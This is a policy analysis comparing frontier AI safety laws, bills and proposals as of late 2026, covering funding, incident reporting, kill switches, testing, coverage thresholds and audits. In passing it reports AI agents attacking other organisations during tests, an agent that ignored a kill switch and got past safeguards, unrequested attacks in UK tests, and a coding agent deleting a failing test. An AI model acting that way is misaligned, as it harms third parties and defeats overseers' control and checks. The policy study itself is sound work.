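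Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says CAISI has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, but reports that its British counterpart has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. Recent documents from OpenAI and Anthropic listed several weaknesses that the British institute had found in their models and none that CAISI had found. This difference is weak evidence about the two teams' skill, because a smaller team has less time to search and the companies chose what to publish.

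Congress gave CAISI $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the previous two years. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, puts CAISI's total funding at about $15 million, including part of a government loan. IFP estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year to carry out all the work in the administration's AI plan, or $26 million for a minimal version. Neither estimate includes ARI's standing examination teams. NIST has requested $28 million for 2027.

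IFP's figure of about $350,000 a year per technical employee, including overheads, allows a rough estimate of what ARI's plan would cost. If there are five developers, and each requires four testers for each of the five risks plus ten people to examine its practices, the plan would need 150 people and cost about $53 million a year, excluding computing. This is over five times CAISI's appropriation but a tiny share of federal spending.

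FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Obernolte thought the centre would need close to $100 million a year, although his bill provides $20 million. Recruitment may be harder than finding the money. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in July that such experts could easily earn more in industry, and he wanted them to join the government for "tours of duty". That would conflict with ARI's restrictions on moving between government and industry. A strict ban would keep out many of the people who know most about frontier models, but under a looser one examiners could inspect companies they hoped to join.

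Political independence is a more serious problem. In April the White House removed the centre's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. His successor resigned within months. A 26 June letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cited reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings. By October the administration had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and planned to move three senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

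Two former officials later said that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) notes that some people expect this to bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money, while critics fear that officials could alter or mute its findings to suit the industry.

Under ARI's plan, government examiners would decide whether each company's safeguards were adequate. A company could challenge an unfair emergency order in court, but it would have no reason to complain about an undeservedly good result. The Federal Reserve has some protection from political pressure because its governors serve long terms and it does not depend on Congress for its yearly budget. ARI borrows the Fed's method of supervision without requiring the same independence, and suggests that the Commerce Department could run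 the whole system.

### Ball's private alternative

Before most of these events, Ball (2025) argued against a central regulator in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. He expected Congress to underfund it even if both parties supported its work, as had happened with the office that enforces export controls on AI chips. CAISI's budget supports this prediction. He also thought government would be slow to adopt the AI tools it would need to supervise AI, and that companies would hesitate to share secrets with officials who might use them in enforcement.

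Ball's other main concern was that the regulator would be captured and come to serve private interests. Developers know more than officials, who tend to defer to them. Professions that AI threatens, such as law and medicine, could also lobby a single regulator to slow AI's spread. Such lobbying is less of a danger under ARI's plan, because the regulator would deal only with severe risks, though it could add new ones. Ball did not think hiring was a problem only for governments, and accepted that the British and American institutes had recruited capable staff.

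He proposed a voluntary system:

1. A government commission licenses several private bodies that are technically competent and independent of the industry. Each writes its own safety standards.
2. A developer chooses one of these bodies, which certifies it and audits it every year.
3. Certification protects the developer from tort lawsuits (claims for compensation) over harm that users cause by misusing its models.
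4. The developer loses this protection if it is reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the private body withdraws its certificate.
5. The commission can revoke the licence of a negligent private body, which ends the protection of every developer it has certified.

Ball compared AI to the telephone network, whose owner does not have to compensate the victims when a caller commits fraud. Developers would remain liable for their own use of models, so certification would not have protected OpenAI or Anthropic when their agents attacked other organisations during tests. Competition between the private bodies would let them try different methods and keep costs down.

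The last rule is meant to stop developers from choosing the most lenient body, since a disaster at one client could make all the others lose their protection. But if one body had certified most of the industry, the commission might hesitate to expose all those companies to lawsuits at once, in which case the rule would deter little.

The incentive to join is also weakest for the worst harms. A company can't pay more than it owns, so protection from a $1 trillion claim is worth little more to it than protection from a claim just large enough to bankrupt it. Ball suggested that lawmakers could reduce or remove the protection above a certain level of damage, which would help victims of a catastrophe but weaken this incentive further. A developer that preferred to face lawsuits could stay outside the system, and neither the commission nor a private body could stop it from releasing a dangerous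 model.

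## Bills that require only one or a few controls

Some members of Congress have proposed bills built around a single control: incident reporting, a shutdown mechanism or federal testing. A narrow bill gives opponents less to object to. The podcaster Rob Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees signs of supermajorities in Congress for mandatory incident reporting and kill switches, perhaps large enough to override a presidential veto. He thinks a stronger bill might win that many votes only after being weakened until it was of little use. But a single control usually depends on others. For example, an official with the power to shut down a dangerous model first has to learn that the model is dangerous.

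### Reporting only: the AI Incident Reporting Act

Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act in the House on 25 June 2026. His office argued in *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act* that the United States had no clear, formal way to learn when something went wrong with an advanced model. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) lists him as the only sponsor and shows no action after the House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee.

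The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would give the Commerce Department 180 days to set thresholds, based on capability or other factors, and to designate the models and developers that could pose significant risks. The bill itself contains no compute threshold, so it could cover a small but dangerous model. But Commerce would need to know roughly what a model can do before requiring its developer to report on it, and the bill gives the department no tests of its own to find out.

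A developer would have seven days to report after it knew, or reasonably believed, that one of these things had happened:

- a model behaved as if it was trying to evade oversight, deceive its evaluators, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access to other systems;
- someone stole the weights or made a credible attempt to, or a model tried to copy them out itself;
- a model proved capable of materially helping with serious cyberattacks, or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons;
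- a model showed, unprompted, that it could greatly speed up AI research, with serious implications for security or safety;
- only luck, or someone other than the developer, prevented a serious incident of these kinds.

The bill would require developers to report near misses and newly discovered abilities, whereas California's law mostly requires reports after someone has been hurt. Commerce would have to set a shorter deadline for reporting imminent or ongoing dangers. Within 48 hours of receiving such a report, it would have to tell the leaders of both chambers of Congress and the chairs of six committees. The bill exempts the reports from federal and state disclosure laws, so the public would not see them. A developer that failed to report could be fined up to $2 million per day.

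The most unusual provision limits how a developer's report can be used. No one could use the report as evidence against the developer in a lawsuit or administrative proceeding, and no federal, state or local government could use it to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action. Officials could still use it to enforce the reporting duty, or to prevent or respond to a risk to national security or public safety. Victims could still sue using other evidence.

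This protection should make companies more candid, but it could also leave officials unable to act on what they learn. If a developer reported that a user nearly got past its safeguards and obtained instructions for making a pathogen, Commerce could warn other agencies. But it could not use the report to penalise the company for weak safeguards, and the bill gives it no power to withdraw the model. It is also unclear whether a new safety rule prompted by the report would count as preventing a risk, which the bill allows, or as regulating the developer, which it forbids.

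The bill does not require developers to look for dangerous abilities, so a company that tests carelessly will have less to report than one that tests well. A developer can also leave out behaviour that appeared only in a test designed to provoke it, if the model is not in use and the behaviour does not indicate what the model would do in use. The developer would be the first to judge whether this exception applies. The bill would meet Moran's stated aim of getting information to the government, but it would leave others to decide what to do with that information.

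### Shutdown only: the AI Kill Switch Act

Moran also co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. OpenAI had disclosed two days earlier that its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast reported on 26 November that the bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee and that Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

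The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers an AI system only if its development used more than $100 million of computing at market prices, the company offers it to others through an online service, and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read literally, the revenue condition would exclude a new model, which earned nothing the year before. The Secretary of Homeland Security could fix this in the annual update to the definitions that the bill requires.

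A covered company would have to maintain the ability to:

1. stop the system from producing outputs;
2. cut off all its users;
3. suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use;
4. shut the system down completely.

The Secretary would write the detailed rules within 90 days and would also have to consider requiring milder steps than a shutdown, such as slowing a system down, disabling one of its abilities or moving the services that rely on it to an earlier version. These options matter because a sudden shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

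After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary could order a company to use these mechanisms. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but this would not suspend the order. It would have 60 days to challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington, DC. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day. A company whose model brought in $20 billion a year, or about $55 million a day, might prefer to pay, though the attorney general could also ask a court to enforce the order.

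Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes this as a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The text is narrower, because the Secretary must first determine that a covered incident "has occurred". There are four kinds of covered incident:

- a system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
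- its unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage;
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The last of these is very broad. A coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the software is arguably pursuing an unintended goal, so the Secretary could find a covered incident in almost any widely used agent. The main limit is that the order must be proportionate. But the Secretary could not act until a model was involved in an incident, even if tests showed that it could help a novice make a pathogen. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, an imminent risk is enough for an emergency order.

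The bill also excludes anything that happens in structured testing. Broadband Breakfast points out that the Hugging Face breach, which preceded the bill, began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have covered it. A lawyer could argue that an attack on another company is no longer part of a test, but the bill would still not apply to a system that its developer had never offered to anyone else. A company also could not switch off copies of a model whose weights it had published.

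The bill includes one supporting control, a duty to report covered incidents within 15 days. Such reports could help officials understand a slow-moving problem but would come far too late if a model were copying itself across the internet. Officials might learn of such an emergency sooner from victims or the press, as the European Commission did with some of the summer's incidents.

A shutdown mechanism also has to work when a company uses it. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* reports that one OpenAI agent did not respond to a kill switch and got past several other safeguards before people stopped it manually. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* argues that a shutdown power is of little use if nobody has tested the procedure. Lieu's bill does not expressly require drills, although the Secretary's rules could. The bill also excuses any violation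 caused by a technical defect if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovery. A company whose mechanism failed in an emergency might therefore avoid a fine by repairing it afterwards.

### Testing only: the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act on 29 September 2025. The Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee the same day, and Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) records no later action.

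A US bill would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing programme for models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data, model weights and design details. Government testers would try to break a model's safeguards with at least as much skill as outside attackers were likely to have. They would also arrange independent assessments where feasible. The developer would then receive a formal report on the risks.

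A developer that did not comply could not release its model, even by publishing the weights. But a developer that had supplied everything the testers asked for could still release its model, even if they found that it could help a novice make a pathogen. In China, by contrast, officials can keep a public service off the market by withholding its filing.

The penalty is at least $1 million a day. For the model that earns $55 million a day, that minimum is less than 2 percent of sales, so the fine would deter a large developer only if the government sought much more. Biometric Update, however, considers the penalty enough to hurt even the largest companies.

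The bill makes more sense as a way of preparing for later regulation. The U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) aims to give lawmakers empirical data for their decisions. Within 360 days, the Energy Department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, recommending standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements based on the test results. The department would update the plan every year, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

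MIRI is a research institute that warns of human extinction from AI. Its paper *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* welcomes the plan for a permanent system and praises the instruction to study whether AI systems could reach superintelligence and what the government should do about it. The department would have to consider nationalisation as one option.

There is a reasonable case for collecting evidence before giving anyone a veto. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, which favours licensed private verifiers, argues that adequate tests do not exist yet and that nobody can say how much testing is enough to call a model safe. A pass mark set now might block harmless models or approve dangerous ones. However, developers could release models with known dangers while officials worked out where to set the limit.

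Testing before release also misses problems that appear only in use. Biometric Update reports that Daniel Ho of Stanford University called such testing important but "not enough" and urged lawmakers to pair it with incident reports. The bill provides for annual updates to Congress but not for a standing system for reporting incidents.

Another narrow bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, demands less of developers. It would have CAISI track how far AI systems can carry out AI research, but developers could decline to take part, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI*. A proposal from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligence. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that their definition includes systems that match or exceed human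 cognitive abilities. To enforce the ban, officials would need tests to determine whether a model had reached that level.

### Packages of two or more controls

Connecticut has already enacted a law with a small set of controls. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* describes it as focused on internal channels for reporting risks and protection for whistleblowers. Such a law could reveal hidden problems, but the response to them would depend on the company or on powers in other laws.

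The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, proposed three federal controls in November 2026. Lau and colleagues list them as mandatory incident reporting, government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, and liability rules. The three would work better together than any one would alone, because officials would learn of problems from the reports and could respond by halting deployment, while the prospect of lawsuits would give developers a reason to prevent harm.

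The missing control is testing before release. Officials could halt a model because of its risk before a disaster happened, but they would have little evidence about a new model that had not yet caused an incident. Liability only partly makes up for the lack of testing, because the threat of lawsuits is weakest for the most severe harms.

On 19 November Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) mentions safety frameworks, incident reporting, transparency requirements, outside checks, civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Under the outline, states could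 adopt stronger protections.

This is close to the full list in the FRONTIER Act, but it leaves out the Act's ban on stricter state laws. Maloy said companies should be able to show they have "done their homework" before their systems are widely used, which suggests some checking before release. The sponsors had not yet published a bill, and Beyer said they were still seeking advice on the text. The proposal's strength will depend on who does the outside checking and what evidence an emergency order requires.

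### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump's executive order on AI, signed on 2 June 2026, asks developers to give the government early access to their models, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Obernolte and Trahan, Bloomberg Government, 2026) describes this as a voluntary arrangement under which developers submit frontier models for a 30-day review. A developer that declined would break no rule, so the order does not create a minimum set of controls.

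While officials were still considering the idea, Hatheway (2026) argued in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight, and that a system designed with the companies under review would lack independence. Her first objection applies to the order as signed. Still, if a company chose to cooperate, 30 days would give government testers time to find weaknesses that it could repair before release.

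Ten days after signing the order, the administration used a mandatory measure instead, the Commerce Department export-control directive that led Anthropic to take Mythos and Fable offline. According to Lieu, officials had concluded that the models' safeguards were not good enough to prevent catastrophic cyberattacks. The directive affected models already in use, and it appears to be the only publicly documented case of the administration stopping a frontier model over safety.

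The directive shows that a government can stop a model without a law written for the purpose. But Lieu objects that officials had no defined risk thresholds and no options between doing nothing and a shutdown with worldwide effects. Charlie Bullock raised similar objections in a July commentary for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), calling the legal basis potentially questionable and noting that Anthropic had received no due process. A shutdown law could fix these problems by defining what evidence officials need and how a company can appeal.

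### If a test finds a dangerous model

If a developer discovered before release that its new model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, the proposals would lead to different results, assuming each one covers the model.

| Measure | What would happen |
|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act | The developer tells Commerce within seven days, but Commerce gains no power to stop the release |
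| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security cannot order a shutdown, because no covered incident has occurred |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | The Energy Department can test the model and report the danger, but a developer that cooperates can release it |
| Leadership Now Project roadmap | The government could halt deployment if it learned of the danger |
| Executive order of June 2026 | The developer can submit the model for review or release it without one |

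If Congress passed all three bills, Commerce would receive the developer's report and the Energy Department could confirm the danger, but Homeland Security would still have to wait for an incident before acting. Congress could close this gap by letting the Secretary of Homeland Security act on a test result as well.

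## Coverage, evaluation, access restriction and audit compared

The table shows the main laws, bills and proposals as they stood in December 2026. "Required" means that developers in the set's main tier must carry out the control. "Description only" means that a developer must publish how it handles the matter but largely decides the content. The access column covers the security of model weights unless otherwise noted, and the last column names who could stop a model.

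| Set and status | Coverage | Evaluation | Access restriction | Audit | Internal use | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force) | 10^26 FLOP; main duties also need $500 million revenue | Description only | Description only | Absent | Required: risk summaries | Absent |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same as California | Description only | Description only | Absent | Required: risk summaries | Absent |
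| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Same as California | Description only | Description only | Required: compliance | Required: risk summaries | Absent |
| EU AI Act and code (in force) | 10^25 FLOP, or designation | Required | Required | Required: outside testing, with exemptions | Required of signatories | European Commission |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act (in force) | 10^26 FLOP and two other conditions | Required | Absent | Absent | Required | Minister, for a breach |
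| China, *Interim Measures* (in force) | Public services of any size | Required, mostly on content | Absent | Required: official review | Absent | Internet regulator (CAC) |
| FRONTIER Act (bill, under revision) | 10^26 FLOP; heavier duties by revenue and spending | Description, to an official minimum | Description, to an official minimum | Required: compliance, plus adequacy for the largest | Required: risk summaries | Secretary of Commerce |
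| OpenAI's blueprint (June 2026) | No threshold | Required | Required | Required: compliance | Required: outside assessment | Absent |
| Anthropic's framework (June 2026) | 10^25 FLOP and $500 million revenue or $1 billion spending | Required | Required | Required: outside view of the risks | Required: risk reports | Agency or court |
| ARI's plan (August 2026) | 10^26 FLOP and $100 million spent on training | Required, with a pass | Left to the regulator's standards | Required: compliance and adequacy | Required | Named officials, then a court |
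| White House accord (voluntary) | Six signatories | Promised | Absent | Promised | Promised | Absent |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Models that Commerce designates | Absent | Absent | Absent | Required: incident reports | Absent |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | $100 million of computing and $500 million revenue from the system | Absent | Required: ability to cut off users | Absent | Absent | Secretary of Homeland Security, after an incident |
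| AI Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | 10^26 FLOP | Required: by government | Absent | Absent | Absent | Ban on release if the developer withholds material |

### Coverage: two invented developers

Suppose a company called Alder has trained a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and another called Beech has trained one with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. In the last calendar year, Beech had $60 million in revenue and spent $1.5 billion on AI research and development, including at least $100 million on training. Both companies offer their models to the public in every jurisdiction in the table.

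| Set | Alder | Beech |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | No duties | Basic transparency reports and incident reports |
| EU AI Act | All duties for models with systemic risk | The same |
| South Korea | No duties | Duties only if the model meets the other two conditions |
| China | Assessment and filing before release | The same |
| FRONTIER Act | No duties | Safety framework and yearly compliance audit, but no adequacy assessment |
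| Anthropic's framework | Full duties if it earns or spends enough | Full duties |
| ARI's plan | No duties | Full duties |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Duties if Commerce designates it | The same |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No duties unless the system earns $500 million a year | No duties |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | No duties | Government testing |

OpenAI's blueprint has no threshold to apply, and neither company signed the White House accord.

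The two companies differ most in how US law treats them. Alder would have no duties under the three state laws, but in Europe it would have the same duties as the largest developers unless it persuaded the Commission that its model posed no systemic risk. Beech's model took nearly seven times as much computing, but Beech would not need a safety framework in any of the three states because its revenue is far below $500 million.

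CSIS and METR disagree about whether SB 53 applies to Beech. CSIS describes the law as covering only developers with at least $500 million in revenue, which would leave Beech with no duties. METR cites the statute section by section and describes a lighter tier of duties with no revenue test. METR's reading is correct, so California would learn of a serious incident at Beech but could not ask for the company's safety plan.

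Whether a developer is covered can depend on the period over which a proposal counts spending. If Beech had spread the same $1.5 billion evenly over three years, the FRONTIER Act would still count it as a large developer, because the bill adds up spending over 36 months. Anthropic's framework would not cover it, because $500 million a year is half the framework's yearly threshold.

The compute threshold also affects how many models a law covers. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed three models above 10^26 FLOP (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. By that count, the EU's threshold of 10^25 covers about six times as many models as the American threshold of 10^26. The count above 10^26 is probably too low, since all three models date from 2025 and developers rarely publish how much compute they used.

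A Michigan bill, H.B. 4668, would instead set thresholds in dollars. According to CSIS, it would cover a model that cost more than $5 million in computing if its developer had spent over $100 million on models in the previous 12 months. CSIS thinks the sponsors had in mind DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that reportedly cost about $6 million. Alder's training run would almost certainly have cost more than $5 million, so its duties would depend on its total spending on models. This approach can cover a cheap model from a well-funded laboratory, which no version of the 10^26 threshold can. CSIS warns that the clause may not survive, because New York dropped a similar one.

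### Evaluation: describing, testing and passing

The three state laws specify no tests and require a developer only to describe its testing. However, METR points out that a large developer must publish the results of the risk assessments its framework calls for, and concludes that the law therefore requires the developer to carry them out. This duty covers only the testing the developer has promised. The FRONTIER Act would work similarly, except that an official would set minimum contents for the framework.

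The EU's Act and South Korea's Act require developers to test or assess their models regardless of what the developers have promised, and the proposals from OpenAI and Anthropic would do the same. The EU's code is by far the most specific about what a proper test needs. According to METR's summary, evaluators may need access to the model's answers, written reasoning and internal activity, its training data, the instructions its developer gives it, and the results of earlier tests. South Korea's Act requires developers to assess risks but has no comparable list.

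Few sets require a model to pass. China does, mostly on forbidden content, and so do the EU's code and ARI's plan.

Suppose a test shows that a model could help a novice make a pathogen. In California the developer would have to publish a summary of the result and follow its own framework, which might not require any further action. Under OpenAI's blueprint it would have to respond publicly to the government's findings, and could then release the model. Under the EU's code it could not release the model until it had reduced the risk to a level it had previously defined as acceptable. Under ARI's plan it would have to satisfy the government.

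The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, does not clearly require companies to do exactly what a licensed verifier judges necessary to reduce catastrophic risks. In June, an aide to Trahan had told Transformer, for *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, that the bill would include this stricter requirement.

Most of the sets name risks that developers should look for, and the lists overlap heavily. The three state laws, the EU's code, OpenAI, Anthropic and ARI all include biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The state laws add crimes such as murder and extortion that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. The EU's code and ARI add harmful manipulation. OpenAI, Anthropic and ARI add automated AI research, which none of the state laws lists. South Korea's Act refers only to broad effects on life, physical safety and fundamental rights. According to the National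 Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, the White House accord mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and the possibility of models breaking into systems in unintended ways.

A list of required risks matters most when a company would prefer not to look for one of them. A developer that never tested how much its models speed up the development of their successors would not be ignoring any risk listed in the state laws. The EU's code leaves less room for this omission, because signatories must also search for risks beyond the four compulsory ones.

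For models that a company uses only in-house, the proposals differ mainly in who assesses the risk. Under the state laws, the developer assesses it. OpenAI's blueprint would bring in outsiders, as would the FRONTIER Act for the largest developers.

### Access restriction: weights, users and orders

Securing model weights is the most widely accepted kind of access restriction. CSIS found such measures in every framework it compared except Anthropic's 2025 transparency proposal, and called the omission surprising. Anthropic's June 2026 framework included them. California law requires large developers to follow the security measures they themselves describe, while the EU's code specifies which attackers every signatory must at least keep out.

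Limits on users are much rarer. Of the sets in the table, none tells every covered developer to check who its customers are or to reserve a dangerous capability for a vetted group. Several come close:

- The EU's code lists restricted access among the measures a developer can take if a model's risk is unacceptable, but the developer can choose another.
- The AI Kill Switch Act would make companies able to suspend particular users, but would not require them to do so without an order.
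- An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could apply to certain customers or uses.
- China's assessment requires a service to refuse certain questions, whoever asks them.

Anderljung and colleagues proposed in 2023 that developers should verify customers' identity if a model had both severe risks and safe uses. SB 1047 and a 2024 framework from four US senators would also have required identity checks, but for people renting computing power rather than people using a finished model.

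OpenAI restricted the cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra, though no law required it to. On 1 September 2026 the company classed Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its own safety framework. It said only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. The release began two days later. In its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI said it planned to reach ordinary paying customers within days with a version that refuses advanced cyber requests, and to widen access to less restricted versions through a programme called Daybreak.

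This restriction is narrower than Anthropic's in April, which kept the public from using Mythos at all. Most customers can still use Astra for everything else, so OpenAI gives up less revenue than it would by withholding the whole model. That makes the measure easier for a company to adopt voluntarily, and perhaps easier for a legislature to require. But OpenAI decided which requests counted as advanced and who could join the tester group, and it can change both decisions.

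OpenAI has signed the EU's code, so it had to show that Astra's risks were acceptable before offering the model in Europe, and the limits may have been part of its case. California law requires OpenAI to follow any limits it promises in its published framework. Neither EU nor California law would have stopped it from choosing a different safeguard.

Limits on users also don't prevent a model from causing harm on its own initiative. The UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version of Astra without OpenAI's automatic cyber filters. In 29.2 percent of simulated runs, the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. The filters might have caught some of these attacks, but checking the customer's identity would not have.

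Governments can also restrict access by order, as with the June export controls on Anthropic's models. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) describe a second case, in which the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider this kind of presidential regulation less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute.

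The White House accord omits such orders, and the Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* criticises it for not specifying when, how or on what grounds the government may intervene. Cato generally favours self-regulation, so its complaint suggests that companies would also benefit from written grounds for an order.

### Audit: what the outsider judges

An audit's value depends on what the outsider has to judge, and also on who chooses the outsider.

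| Set | Question for the outsider | Who chooses | How often | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Did the company follow its framework and publish its reports? | Developer | Yearly | Summary and redacted report |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Did the company follow its framework? | Developer | Yearly | Summary and redacted report |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Are the safeguards adequate? | Developer, from licensed bodies | At least every six months | Redacted report |
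| EU code | How dangerous is the model? | Developer | For each new model, then at least every six months for the most capable | A summary, only where necessary |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Did the company comply? | Developer | Yearly | Not specified |
| Anthropic's framework | Did the company judge the risks correctly? | Developer, unless government assigns evaluators | With risk reports, at least every six months | The evaluator's own view |
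| ARI's plan | Did the company comply, and are its practices adequate? | Government at first | Before release and afterwards | Test results |
| White House accord | Do the company's internal controls work? | Developer | Not specified | Not specified |

METR's reading of the Illinois statute confirms that the audit covers only compliance, because the statute does not require the auditor to assess whether a model is safe. METR also notes that the framework duty and the audit duty do not begin until January 2028.

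Suppose an Illinois developer's framework says that managers will "consider" the results of a biological test before release. If the model does badly and the managers release it after considering the result, the company has done what it promised, so a compliance auditor would have little to report. An adequacy assessor could object both to the decision and to the framework that allows it.

The Illinois auditor does have some wider duties. In the report, the auditor must assess the company's internal controls, explain any material departures from the framework and recommend how to correct them. A good auditor could therefore describe a weak safety programme in some detail, even while certifying that the company had complied.

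Auditors and evaluators also get different kinds of access. In Illinois, the developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. These are mainly records, and the developer can restrict copying, require a confidentiality agreement and insist that the auditor read them on its premises. An evaluator under the EU's code works with the model itself, and may need a version with few safeguards. An auditor can use records to check whether a company ran its tests, but needs access to the model to find out whether the tests missed something.

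In most sets, the developer chooses and pays the outsider. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act try to limit the resulting pressure by forbidding financial ties, and both ban compliance audit fees that depend on the result. ARI goes further and proposes paying verifiers from a common fund, as Anthropic also suggested. Under the White House accord, companies may hire any auditor they like. Cato considers this an advantage because it avoids the delays of government licensing. It adds that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, could act against a company that broke its public promise. The National Law Review notes that the accord sets no technical standard for what the auditor must test, so a company could keep its promise with a very shallow audit.

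Representative Josh Gottheimer has called for mandatory government review of the most advanced models and said that outside audits alone are not enough, according to Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*. The commentary favors a private market for assessors but warns that a shortage of them could hold up new companies as effectively as a ban. Under the FRONTIER Act, only the largest developers would need a licensed assessor, so a shortage would affect them first.

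Audit rules have often been dropped during negotiation. CSIS notes that New York, like California, dropped an outside check from its bill, while the Michigan bill still has one. CSIS also reports that the Illinois and Michigan texts place duties on the evaluators themselves, with possible penalties. It worries that this could discourage independent researchers from doing evaluations.

### What published comparisons found

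Four published comparisons reach different conclusions about how much the sets agree, partly because they chose different cases.

The narrowest selection is in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which John Bailey wrote for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. He finds that the California, New York and Illinois laws all rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. He considers compulsory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. He may be right, but comparing three laws that follow the same template cannot test that claim. A fairer test would compare them with the EU's code, which goes beyond disclosure without prescribing every safeguard.

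METR published its comparison in January 2026 and updated it on 28 July. It covers the laws that already bind frontier developers or soon will, namely the same three and the EU's Act with its code. It finds that the US and EU laws cover similar risks and require similar documents, but that the EU's code is much more detailed about testing. METR does not rank the laws or assess whether they are sufficient. The comparison cites individual sections, which makes it the most useful of the four for checking what a law requires.

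CSIS compared nine texts: six state bills, including the vetoed SB 1047, the EU's code, the Seoul commitments and Anthropic's 2025 proposal. It chose Anthropic's proposal over other companies' documents because Anthropic wrote it for legislators while they were debating the main state bills. CSIS found that all nine texts share four duties: to write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess risks and reduce them. They differ in which companies, models and harms they cover. The newer state laws no longer include two stronger controls, a shutdown capability and a ban on releasing models that are too dangerous.

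CSIS describes this agreement as an emerging global baseline. But it also says that many of the same companies, academics and campaigners helped to shape the texts. Bengio, for example, supported SB 1047 and then helped to lead the work on the EU's code. Texts shaped by many of the same people would be likely to agree even if better controls existed. The selection also leaves out South Korea and China. China's measures do not require companies to publish a safety framework, so the texts would not all have agreed if China had been included.

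CSET's *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) examines the assumptions that five American proposals depend on. The proposals were chosen for variety and came from industry (OpenAI's 2023 account of its own practices), civil society (*Zero Trust AI Governance*), academia (*Frontier AI Regulation*), a state government (SB 1047) and members of Congress (the senators' 2024 framework). Each had to recommend concrete actions, and four of the five dealt mainly with frontier models.

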